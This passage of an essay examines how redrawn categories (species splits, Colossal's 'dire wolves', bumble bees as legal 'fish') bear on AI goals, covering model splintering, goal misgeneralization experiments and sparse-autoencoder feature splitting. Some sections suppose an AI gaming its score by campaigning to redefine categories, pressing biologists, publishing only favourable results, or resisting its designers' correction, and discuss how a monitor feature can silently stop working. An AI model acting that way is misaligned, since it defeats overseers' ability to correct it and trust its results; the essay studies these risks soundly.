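This is never negative and is largest when the halves separated long ago and are both in great danger. The other measure, HEDGE, scores each species by how much the expected loss would fall if its survival were certain. Splitting a species leaves the scores of all other species unchanged but always raises the score of the animals that were split.

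An earlier study found that a related score was robust to splitting, but it compared scores by species name, and after a split the old name covers fewer animals. Robuchon and colleagues show how much this matters using a species whose two halves diverged 1 million years ago and have extinction risks of 0.9 and 0.5. The old name's score rises by 0.05 million years if the safer half keeps the name and by 0.45 million years if the other half does. If the comparison covers the same animals before and after the split, which means securing both halves, the score rises by 0.95 million years.

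They then applied the measures to rhinos. The IUCN treats the white rhino as one species with two subspecies: the southern, which is Near Threatened, and the northern, whose last male has died. Some biologists consider them separate species. Under the paper's risk estimates, and with the white rhino's overall risk unchanged, the split would raise the expected number of rhino species lost by a third, from about 2.96 to 3.93. The expected loss of branch length would rise by at most 5%, from 29.0 million years to between 29.2 and 30.4 million.

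The range is wide because estimates of when the two rhinos diverged run from 0.2 to 1.4 million years ago. The northern white rhino ranks fifth of six for conservation priority with the most recent date, but moves ahead of the Indian rhino into fourth place with the older dates tested. Branch length is therefore less sensitive than a count, but it can still change which animal gets help.

Robuchon and colleagues regard the increase as a correction. In their view, conservationists who ignore a valid split underestimate how much evolutionary history is at risk, and recognizing the northern white rhino as a species earlier might have brought it more help. This argument is persuasive if the split comes with new evidence that two populations have long been separate, but less so if everyone already knew their history and taxonomists only changed their rank.

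### A test for an AI's goal

None of these studies is about AI, but the example suggests a way to test an AI's goal. The AI's designers would change only which groups count as species, and keep everything the AI believes about the animals, their ancestry and their chances of survival the same. If the AI then prefers a different plan, its goal depends on the labels. The designers should compare plans rather than total scores, because adding the same amount to every outcome's score would change the totals without affecting what the AI does.

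Suppose an AI can make either B or all of A's animals safe, and B has a 0.4 chance of extinction. An AI that minimises the expected number of species lost chooses B before the split, since 0.4 is more than 0.1. After the split it chooses A, because saving both halves prevents an expected loss of 0.63 species. An AI that minimises the expected loss of branch length chooses B both times, because saving B prevents an expected loss of 4 million years, while saving A prevents 1.0 million before the split and 1.53 million after it. The split would reverse the first AI's choice if B's risk were anywhere between 0.1 and 0.63, but would reverse the second AI's choice only if that risk were between 0.1 and about 0.15.

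An AI could remove the remaining sensitivity by including known forks in its tree whether or not taxonomists call the branches species. The two halves of A would then contribute their extra million years from the start, and the AI's priorities would change only when it learned something new, such as that the halves had diverged earlier than it thought. Its designers would still have to decide how recent a fork can be and still be included, since every population has some history of its own.

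Failing the test is not always a fault. A donor may want to save whatever biologists consider a species, and an AI working for that donor should change its plans when biologists change their minds. But an AI with this goal could also improve its score by persuading biologists to recognise more species among the animals it already protects.

A goal can also pass the test and still be bad. If an AI's goal were to have as many living rhinos as possible, reclassifying them would not affect it, but the AI would have no special reason to save the last northern white rhinos if the same money could produce more southern ones.

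## Dire wolves and bees: boundaries drawn by interested parties

People whose success depends on whether something fits a category can sometimes succeed by changing the category's definition. In April 2025, the Dallas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. Many biologists replied that the company had made an unusual grey wolf.

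### Twenty edits to a grey wolf

Colossal's scientists edited the DNA of grey wolf blood cells and used them to clone embryos, which dogs carried to term. Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* reports that the scientists made 20 changes at 14 places in the genome. Fifteen of these matched DNA from two dire wolves that lived 13,000 and 72,000 years ago, and the other five came from elsewhere. One dire wolf variant linked to pale fur, for example, can make grey wolves blind and deaf. The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean* reports that the company instead made the coats white through a gene pathway from domestic dogs.

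The genomes of the two species differ by about 12 million DNA letters. If each of the 15 matching changes altered one letter, the scientists copied about one difference in 800,000. Colossal Biosciences nevertheless states in *Is Colossal's Dire Wolf Really a Dire Wolf?* that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA and that the other 0.5% "is precisely what Colossal has restored". That can't be right, because the 0.5% is those same 12 million letters.

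Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, defended the name using the morphological species concept, which defines a species by its appearance. TweakTown's *Sorry, Dire Wolf fans* quotes her as saying, "if they look like this animal, then they are the animal". Biologists use rival definitions of a species, so Colossal could reasonably choose one, but it still had to show that its animals met it.

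That is difficult because nobody has seen a living dire wolf. The two male pups were about 20% heavier than grey wolves of the same age, which fits the fossils. It is less certain that dire wolves had white coats like the pups'. Tom Gilbert, a geneticist who advises Colossal and helped to analyse the ancient genomes, thinks a dire wolf would have looked like "a slightly larger coyote". Colossal replies that both genomes contain variants for light fur.

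The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) objects in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"* that under Shapiro's definition a breeder could produce a dire wolf by selecting big, white dogs. A defender could demand a closer resemblance, including the skull and teeth, but then Colossal would have more to prove. Biologists who define species by descent would reject even a perfect copy, because its ancestors were grey wolves.

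The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which covers wild dogs and wolves, rejected the name within two weeks. In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), the group wrote that the animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies, meaning substitutes for an extinct species that bring some conservation benefit. It saw no evidence that the pups looked like dire wolves rather than grey wolves. It also pointed out that the dire wolf's prey, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, were gone, and that grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's place in the ecosystem.

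Colossal Biosciences claims to meet IUCN's 2016 principles on proxies of extinct species. But Philip Seddon, who chaired the group that devised them, called the pups genetically modified wolves and told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever". Colossal's own *Alignment of Colossal’s Dire Wolf De-Extinction Project with IUCN SSC Guiding Principles* calls them "proxy dire wolves", accepts that they must differ significantly from the originals, and agrees that grey wolves already fill the ecological role. The company's technical measure of success is whether it made the 20 edits it had chosen. Its other targets include getting at least two conservation programmes to adopt its methods by 2027. These are sensible ways to judge a technology, but the company could meet all of them without making anything like a dire wolf.

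Shapiro's standard for de-extinction also seems to have changed. In a 2015 book she argued that successful de-extinction required a wild population, but she now counts these animals as a success, even though Colossal does not plan to release them. She has also said plainly that they are grey wolves with 20 edits. Coyne describes the definition by appearance as a retreat from that admission, but Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* indicates that she had used the definition earlier. Anyone who followed the argument could find out what Colossal meant by "dire wolf", but not from the announcement that "the first de-extinct animals are here" alone.

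### What officials took from the announcement

The name "dire wolf" affected how officials talked about living species, though Love Dalén, another of Colossal's scientific advisers, called the controversy a storm in a teacup over a common name. Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, welcomed the dire wolf's return in a post on X in April 2025 and presented de-extinction as a foundation for conservation. He wrote that people should celebrate removals from the endangered species list, not additions to it. His department includes the Fish and Wildlife Service, which manages the list. Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes* describes contacts between Burgum and Colossal's chief executive, Ben Lamm, from 2023 onwards.

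Burgum's conclusion would not follow even if the pups were dire wolves. A few animals in captivity do not replace a wild population, and a species that lost its habitat would still have nowhere to live. The Canid Specialist Group warned that making such animals might weaken the protection of grey wolves in the United States.

In June 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service signed an agreement with Colossal to preserve cells and tissue from threatened species. *Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation of Imperiled Species* (Department of the Interior, 2026) presents the agreement as a complement to existing conservation methods and commits no federal money. *Trump Admin Moves to Preserve Cells and DNA of Imperiled Species* (Zimmer and Einhorn, 2026) reports that scientists consider such collections a critical backup. It also reports growing concern that attempts to revive species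 will erode support for protecting habitat, at a time when the administration is weakening the Endangered Species Act.

In September, Colossal's charitable foundation began a $4 million partnership with IUCN's Species Survival Commission, the network to which the Canid Specialist Group belongs. *Colossal Foundation and IUCN Launch $4 Million Push* (Watson, 2026) reports that IUCN keeps its scientific independence and existing standards. The company now helps fund the network whose experts judge its claims, though the partnership is not evidence that IUCN has changed its view of the wolves.

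Colossal announced two more pups on 1 December 2026, bringing the total to five. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future* (2026) reports that the scientists edited the same genes in cells from a different grey wolf. The company wants a captive population that can breed naturally, ideally with DNA from 50 wolves, and has used two so far. In *Time*, Kluger's *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest* (2026) uses the company's name for the animals without quotation marks. If enough people do the same, "dire wolf" may come to include them in everyday English, much as Dupré thinks "fish" came to exclude whales, but the ice age species would still be extinct.

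### Bumble bees as fish

In 2018, conservation groups asked California's Fish and Game Commission to protect four species of bumble bee. The state's endangered species law covers birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but does not mention insects. The commission accepted the bees as candidates for listing in 2019, and almond growers and other farming groups sued.

The commission relied on section 45 of the Fish and Game Code, which defines "fish" to include molluscs, crustaceans, invertebrates and amphibians. Bees are invertebrates, so the definition covers them if read literally. A trial judge ruled that the legislature had meant only invertebrates that live in water, but a state appeal court reversed that ruling in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022).

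The appeal judges accepted that "fish" ordinarily means animals that live in water, and that the legal definition was ambiguous. As evidence of what the legislature had meant, they cited the Trinity bristle snail, a land animal that the commission had listed in 1980. When legislators passed the present endangered species law in 1984, they kept the protection of animals already listed. The snail could have qualified only as a "fish", so the judges concluded that the legislature had not limited the word to aquatic animals. They also read the law broadly because its purpose was to protect wildlife.

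The snail is good evidence that a "fish" can live on land, but weaker evidence that the term covers insects, because snails are molluscs and the definition names molluscs separately. California's attorney general had concluded in 1998 that the law did not cover insects. The growers could also ask why the law lists amphibians separately if "fish" already includes them. The state's supreme court declined to hear the case. Its chief justice explained that this did not endorse the ruling and that the legislature could clarify the law.

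Calling bees fish is less misleading than calling Colossal's animals dire wolves, though it sounds stranger. Legislators had published their definition decades before anyone asked about bumble bees, and the ruling decided only whether the commission could protect the bees, not how biologists should classify them. Colossal applied its definition to animals it had made, and its announcement used the ordinary name of an extinct species without the qualification.

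Both sides in the bee case had interests too. The conservation groups wanted more protection, the growers wanted less regulation, and the commission was defending its own power. But none of them could settle the law's meaning alone. The judges had to justify their reading from the law's text and history, and legislators could still change it. Colossal had many critics, but no comparable body could overrule its use of the name.

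### Should anyone govern species lists?

Taxonomists have argued about whether an international body should govern how they classify species. In *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation* (2017), Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis complained that any taxonomist could split or merge species, whatever the effects on laws and budgets. They wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences to take the lead in governing the world's species lists and setting rules for how taxonomists draw boundaries between species.

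Scott Thomson and well over a hundred colleagues replied in *Taxonomy Based on Science Is Necessary for Global Conservation* (2018) that a species boundary is a scientific hypothesis, which other researchers can test and reject. They argued that a committee would be putting politics above evidence if it restricted revisions because they were inconvenient, and that conservation laws should adapt to changes in taxonomy rather than the reverse.

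Each side had identified a real danger. Without governance, officials may adopt whichever classification suits them, but a governing committee could protect an outdated classification or come under pressure itself. Garnett, Christidis, Thomson and others later agreed on a compromise in *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (2020). An accountable body would decide without outside interference which species to put on the official list, and researchers could still publish conflicting classifications.

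That compromise does not remove values from classification. In *Biological Species*, Brigandt gives the example of the Alabama sturgeon, which is a critically endangered species under one species concept, but under another belongs to a species that is not in danger. So the choice of concept affects whether the fish gets protection. Brigandt reports that, for this reason, many philosophers think practical aims can legitimately influence the choice. Preventing malaria is another such aim. Only some *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry the disease to people, and defining species by interbreeding helped researchers tell the carriers from the rest.

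The argument is convincing when the evidence leaves the choice open, but it does not justify every influence. Suppose officials pick a concept because it makes the sturgeon a species, then say they must protect the fish because it is a species. They have hidden their real reason, and opponents can respond by picking the other concept. It would be more honest to announce a concept and its purpose in advance, then apply it even when the result is unwelcome. Colossal, for example, would have to accept a rival's large white dogs as dire wolves if they looked enough like its own animals.

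### Success by redefinition

An AI could have the same opportunity as Colossal, although the biologists and judges in these disputes were not discussing AI. Suppose its designers tell it to bring back the dire wolf and give it one point if a dire wolf exists in 2050. It can pursue research with a 5% chance of producing an animal that everyone would accept as a dire wolf, or it can make lookalikes and campaign for a definition that includes them, with a 60% chance of success. (These numbers are invented.) If the official definition in 2050 determines the score, the campaign has an expected score of 0.60 and the research 0.05.

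In general, let *B* be a possible boundary for the category and V(*a*, *B*) the value of action *a* if that boundary applies. The agent is maximising

EU(*a*) = Σ_B P(*B* | *a*)·V(*a*, *B*)

The trouble comes from P(*B* | *a*), because the agent can choose an action that makes a convenient boundary more likely.

Arbital proposes that an agent should treat the boundaries of what it values as a historical fact, and not as something that depends on its future choices. The proposal is one line in a list of analyses that someone should carry out, with no method attached. A natural way to write it is

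EU(*a*) = Σ_B P(*B*)·V(*a*, *B*)

where P(*B*) is the agent's present belief about what its designers meant when they gave the instruction. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that they meant to include lookalikes, making lookalikes is worth 0.02, and the research is better at 0.05. The campaign adds nothing, since it cannot change what the designers meant in the past.

The agent may still exploit an ambiguity that already exists. If it gave lookalikes a 10% chance of counting, it would make them instead of doing the research. But it would have good reason to ask the designers first. It would have no reason to press them for a particular answer, because it would learn little about what they had meant from an answer given under pressure.

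### Allowing honest revisions

The proposal would be useless if it also stopped the agent from learning. Biologists used to put the dire wolf in the genus *Canis* with the grey wolf. Scientific American's *Dire Wolves Were Not Really Wolves, New Genetic Clues Reveal* reports on a genetic study that found the two were not closely related. The researchers suggested a separate genus, *Aenocyon*. An agent with instructions about *Canis dirus* could easily accept this change, because its designers had meant the animals that left the fossils, and the study gave the agent a better account of those animals.

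The agent should also accept good evidence from interested parties. Colossal's ancient genomes suggest that dire wolves arose when two extinct lineages interbred. The company has published the data, so other geneticists can check the finding. The agent could accept this account of dire wolf ancestry and still reject the name "dire wolf" for Colossal's pups.

It could even do such research itself. If it plans a study *a* with possible results *e*, its beliefs should satisfy

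Σₑ P(*e* | *a*)·P(*B* | *e*, *a*) = P(*B*)

Any one result may change the agent's mind, but the agent cannot expect the study to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. This holds only if the agent judges the evidence correctly and its own beliefs determine its score. If a committee determines the score, the agent can raise it by publishing only the favourable results.

Cases are harder when the designers never meant anything definite. Brigandt describes evidence from the 1990s that guinea pigs were more closely related to horses and primates than to mice. If that were right, biologists who wanted "rodents" to be a complete branch of the evolutionary tree would have to exclude guinea pigs or include horses and people. Someone who had told an agent to control rodents would surely not have meant people, but might never have considered whether guinea pigs counted. The agent could then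 search the historical record and find no answer.

The designers could settle such a case with a new decision, as California's legislators could for bees. But the agent can influence a decision that hasn't been made yet. It would have to work out what the designers would decide without its influence, which is a hypothetical question, not a historical one.

Fixing the boundary at what the designers originally meant can also give the agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the designers first wanted a dire wolf that closely matched the original, and later decide that a harmless lookalike would do. If the agent scores its plans by the first goal, plans that let the designers change that goal will score lower, and it may try to stop them. Arbital lists the proposal under corrigibility, which means an agent's willingness to let people correct it. The agent would have to accept an honest change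 of mind without having a reason to cause one.

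## Trained networks whose concepts come apart

Most of the agents described so far started with a written instruction or counting rule, but a trained neural network usually learns a concept from examples. If two properties always occur together in those examples, the training does not determine which one the network should follow when a new case has only one of them.

Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a factory robot that sorts two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, furry eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. A supervisor labels them by colour alone, but the robot also notices shape, texture and glow. As long as these four properties always vary together, the robot can sort correctly using any one of them or a mixture.

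In one of Armstrong's odder mixtures, the robot gives an object 1 point for being a cube, half a point for being smooth and half a point for being dark, then subtracts 1 point if it is red. An ordinary rube scores 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 and an ordinary blegg scores 0, as the supervisor wanted, even though the robot penalises rubes for being red. But a smooth, dark, blue cube would score 2, so the robot would value it twice as much as a real rube.

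Armstrong calls the wider problem "model splintering". It occurs when an agent moves from one imperfect model of the world to another, and a goal that made sense in the first is undermined or undefined in the second.

### Refining a model

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as colour or temperature. E is the set of environments where the model is supposed to work, described by their features. Q is a probability distribution, so Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that an environment in the group E₂ is also in the group E₁. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, F includes mass and velocity, E leaves out extreme speeds, and Q expresses the laws of motion.

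A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, refines the first if it covers at least the same environments and predicts them at least as well. To compare the two, Armstrong uses a map *q* from some of the new environments, E*₀, to the old ones. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart. The new model's predictions about the old environments are then

Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(*q*⁻¹(E₁) | *q*⁻¹(E₂))

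where *q*⁻¹(E₁) contains all the new environments that *q* maps into E₁. These predictions must be at least as good as Q, judged by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity.

For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount in the same way for all gases. The van der Waals equation also accounts for the volume of the molecules themselves, which differs between gases. A litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure therefore becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and *q* discards the difference. A goal of keeping a tank at a certain pressure carries over to the new model, because both models include pressure. A goal of producing a litre of gas now covers many different products, and the old model gave no reason to prefer one.

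To extend a reward function R to the new model, the agent needs a function R* that agrees with R wherever the models overlap, so that R*(*e**) = R(*q*(*e**)) for every *e** in E*₀. This works like de Blanc's U∘φ, but only within E*₀, so it doesn't determine the value of entirely new environments. A reward function splinters if it has several natural extensions that disagree.

Without the word "natural" in the definition, almost any reward would splinter, because the agent could always consider a rule such as "count red objects, except that one". Armstrong excludes these rules by requiring simplicity, but admits that the definition is loose and that splintering is a matter of degree. Extra detail does not always cause splintering. For example, if the robot learns to distinguish red rubes from reddish-purple ones, it can go on counting both.

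An agent can also miss a splintering by taking small steps. Suppose the robot trains on red cubes and blue eggs but records only their colours. It then moves to a world where colour and shape vary independently, and it keeps counting red things, even after it starts recording shapes too. Each step seems natural, but the original labels fit "cube" just as well as "red". Armstrong therefore wants the agent to compare each new model with its model of the training environment, not only with the previous version.

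### When the goal splinters

Armstrong recommends that an agent become more cautious as its reward splinters, and ask people for guidance at those points. A cautious agent might judge each plan by the lowest score the plan gets from any remaining version of its reward. The robot could put a furry red cube aside until someone decided what it was. AIXI would have no trigger for this caution, because it changes the probabilities of its programs after every observation, and nothing in its method marks a move from classical to quantum physics as unusual.

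Asking people helps only if they know the answer. Armstrong's example is honour, which once seemed to be a single thing but has since split into reputation, chastity, integrity, vengeance and much else. An ancient Greek who told an AI to increase people's honour could not have said in advance which of these it should keep. Armstrong expects happiness to split in a similar way, and thinks people will then have to choose what it covers. Some choices would still be clearly wrong, such as letting happiness cover statues of happy people.

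Even an unambiguous extension can be a mistake. In one commenter's hypothetical example, the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The robot easily recognises both but should not sort them.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong combines two problems: errors on unfamiliar inputs and harmful revisions to a system's model. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and then receives a picture of a white cat. It may call the cat a dog, but it has not revised its model, because it still describes pictures using the same features. Designers can watch for changes in the environment to prevent the first problem, but to prevent the second they have to change how the system updates itself. Armstrong replied that methods for one problem might work for the other, and the commenter agreed that the remedies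 might be much the same once either problem had occurred.

The objection limits what the experiments on this problem can show. They test networks on new combinations of familiar features, but none introduces a discovery like the neutron.

### Smiling faces and moved coins

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end, so getting the coin and going to the right end always earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

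More varied training can prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But designers can only vary features they know about. In 1900, nobody could have trained a diamond-making agent on carbon with different numbers of neutrons.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, looked for a method that would need less foresight. It described a test called HappyFaces in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. ("Concept extrapolation" means extending a concept safely from one model to another.) The test uses photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled photographs, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. A second, unlabelled set includes some mismatches. A program has to use both sets to produce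 two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, so that a person can then choose the one that was wanted.

The test is harder when there are fewer mismatches. Aligned AI's best scores were 0.925 with 10% of the unlabelled photographs mismatched, and an average of 0.903 as that share ranged from zero to 30%. These scores are less impressive given that a program can reach 0.75 without separating the features. If it used the word for both tasks, it would get one entirely right and the other half right. The company compared its method with one from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which searches for classifiers that fit the labelled examples but give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones. That method works best when about half the photographs are mismatched.

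A commenter pointed out that a program could treat the test as a clustering problem, sorting the unlabelled photographs into four groups and then using the labelled ones to identify the two groups in which face and word agree. The test's designers also made sure there were exactly two features to find, but an agent in the world would not know how many ways its concept could divide.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the company's algorithm, ACE, to the problem of the moved coin. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. The algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one that matched reaching the right end and one that matched getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average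 of the two. For the full version, a person looked at a typical picture for each candidate and chose one, and the agent then trained on that reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

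The standard agent did only slightly better than one that kept moving right, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin, but it failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Because ACE is proprietary, other researchers cannot easily check how it found the two candidates.

The training data could not distinguish the two candidates, because every rewarded level fitted both equally well, much as both maps fitted the robot's model of the painting in the crate. ACE let a person supply the missing information by looking at two pictures and choosing a candidate.

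### Values and writing styles

Those experiments used small networks with a single task. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on nine language models in *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025). Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that promoted justice and wrote informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoided harm but wrote informally or one that promoted justice but wrote formally.

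On average, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. All nine scored below 50%, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value improved the results, but not enough to reach 50%.

The user's earlier choices were consistent with both predictions, so a model that followed the writing style had not misread the evidence. The result shows which feature the models relied on by default, and most people would be unhappy with an assistant that cared more about formality than harm. But these preferences came from examples in a prompt, so the experiment does not show what goals the models acquired in training. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

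The essay *Value generalisation 2* argues that AI models from 2026 still cannot reliably extend human values to new situations. An AI can test a factual concept by checking predictions based on it, and drop the concept if it isn't useful. But no experiment can show how far a value should extend, so more data and computing power would not necessarily solve the problem.

The essay's example is weaker than this argument. In a well-known story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded with a plucked chicken. The essay's author described the chicken to Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable as a small, pale fellow who was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human and did not ask whether he might be a chicken. But the author accepts that people would probably give the same answer if they had only that description. A commenter notes that anyone who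 saw the bird would have far more evidence than a few words provide.

### Must concepts come before values?

Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people have to align an AI's concepts with their own before they can try to align its values. They compare the situation to an adult and a young child sharing juice. The child thinks a tall, thin glass contains more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each, so the adult and child may find it hard to agree on a fair division. Similarly, an AI that learned to recognise wolves from the snow in the background would use the word "wolf" for a different concept than people do.

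Fluent conversation does not prove that two speakers share a concept. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who sees someone point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and the speaker's behaviour would fit all three. Rane and colleagues want to judge understanding by whether people and machines share a conceptual structure, which they think will require continuing interaction as well as a shared vocabulary.

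The juice example shows how a difference in concepts can spoil an agreement, but it doesn't show that people must share concepts before they can share values. The adult and the child may both want equal amounts and disagree only about which glasses contain them. People can also cooperate without settling every concept. For example, New Yorkers could all want clean oil while disagreeing about whether whales were fish. Shared concepts wouldn't be enough for agreement either, because two people who agree about everything in chemistry can still disagree about whether carbon-14 diamonds are worth making.

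Still, designers could correct an AI more easily if they could see which concepts it was using. For that, they need a way to find those concepts inside the network.

### Features that split and combine

A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity *x* as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

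*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ fᵢ(*x*)·dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i*, fᵢ(*x*) is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accuracy but limits or penalises the number of features active at once. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and work out what each feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

A larger dictionary often splits the features of a smaller one. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, while a larger one has separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the language model GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By moving features from one dictionary into another, they found that larger dictionaries also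 contained features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as one for the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A dictionary with room for nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square takes only one. The limit on active features favours the combined features, even though colour and shape are the more basic concepts.

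Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another sparse autoencoder on the features of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that represented scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among other things. These breakdowns accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original features. The researchers concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, and advised choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small language models.

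Changing the dictionary changes only the researchers' description of the network, just as reclassifying elephants changed only how taxonomists described them. Splitting is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the broader concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this method inevitably splits concepts that form a hierarchy, so it may split them even when the network represents the hierarchy.

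In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) go further and argue that networks may have a fixed set of basic features after all. If so, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would be handy, but describing a tree alone would then take an extra word to remove the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient once the person has enough different scenes to describe.

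They tested this on two models that convert text into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. They also checked hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and found that the two largest sizes best recovered both broad and narrow categories. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and then returned. In the example they examined, the feature did not disappear when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, which suggests that limiting the number of features used at once may cause much of the splitting.

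This is good evidence that not every feature is an accident of dictionary size. It does not give designers a finished list, because about 30% of the features lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary. A match also required a similarity of only 0.7, where 1 means that two features point in exactly the same direction.

### Tying a monitor to one feature

In data from Peng and colleagues, one feature in a dictionary of 512 represented text beginning with the letter "a". It was active for 96% of the test items that began with "ab" and 88% of those that began with "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active for only 24% and 34%, because new features had taken over those cases. Peng and colleagues did not build a safety monitor, but one that relied on the "a" feature would miss most items beginning with "ab" or "ap" after a switch to the larger dictionary,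 even though the network was the same.

The loss would matter more if the feature represented deception or poisons. Engineers could avoid it by keeping the old dictionary, much as a taxonomist cites "*Microcebus murinus* sec. Groves 1993" to specify which definition of the species they mean. But the old dictionary may no longer fit once they retrain the network itself. They could also track the narrower features along with the broad one, and test the monitor on labelled examples after every change. The tests would reveal cases that the monitor used to catch and now misses, but would not help with cases that nobody had thought to label.

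Using a feature as a goal would be riskier. An AI rewarded for activating the Einstein feature might partly succeed by writing about other German scientists, or by using more words that start with E. If the feature later split, the AI's designers would also have to decide how much to value each part.

### Telling a model that a word has changed

Designers can also tell a language model that a category has changed. Early tests suggested that larger models might be worse at applying the change. In an example from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), models had to give the first digit of π after the prompt redefined it as 462. The smallest model in every family did better than chance, but in more than half of the families the largest model did no better than chance. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar pattern for code. After a line that swapped the names of two standard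 Python functions, larger models were more likely to keep using the names in the normal way.

The strongest current models no longer have this problem. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave three models 1,244 redefinition questions from the earlier test. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. The old trend therefore does not apply to capable models in general, although comparing three models cannot show how the result depends on size.

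A model may still drop a definition when later text conflicts with it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, on 870 pairs of words. For example, they told it to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the newly correct word from 0% to 59%. But if an ordinary sentence about a mouse came between the instruction and the question, the model again gave "mouse" the higher probability. An AI using a revised scientific category would encounter many such sentences, because older documents would still use the old meaning.

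Models have more trouble when nobody gives them the new definition. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, in which some common words had special meanings. Without the definitions, GPT-6-astra answered 36.5% of the questions about these words wrongly, compared with 4.2% for words used in their normal sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse, with 44.2% and 14.8%. (A language model drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the answers, both agreed with 18.)

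The models also gave little sign that anything was missing. When DeepSeek V4 Flash got a question wrong, it often gave the same wrong answer ten more times. For the redefined words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy on the whole set of questions rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the source's definitions, but only to 71% when it was asked to write its own.

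Armstrong's advice to ask for help when a goal splinters depends on the model detecting that a meaning has changed. An AI enforcing a wildlife treaty, for instance, might confidently apply an old meaning of *Loxodonta africana*. Its designers would do better to supply the current definition every time than to wait for the AI to express doubt.

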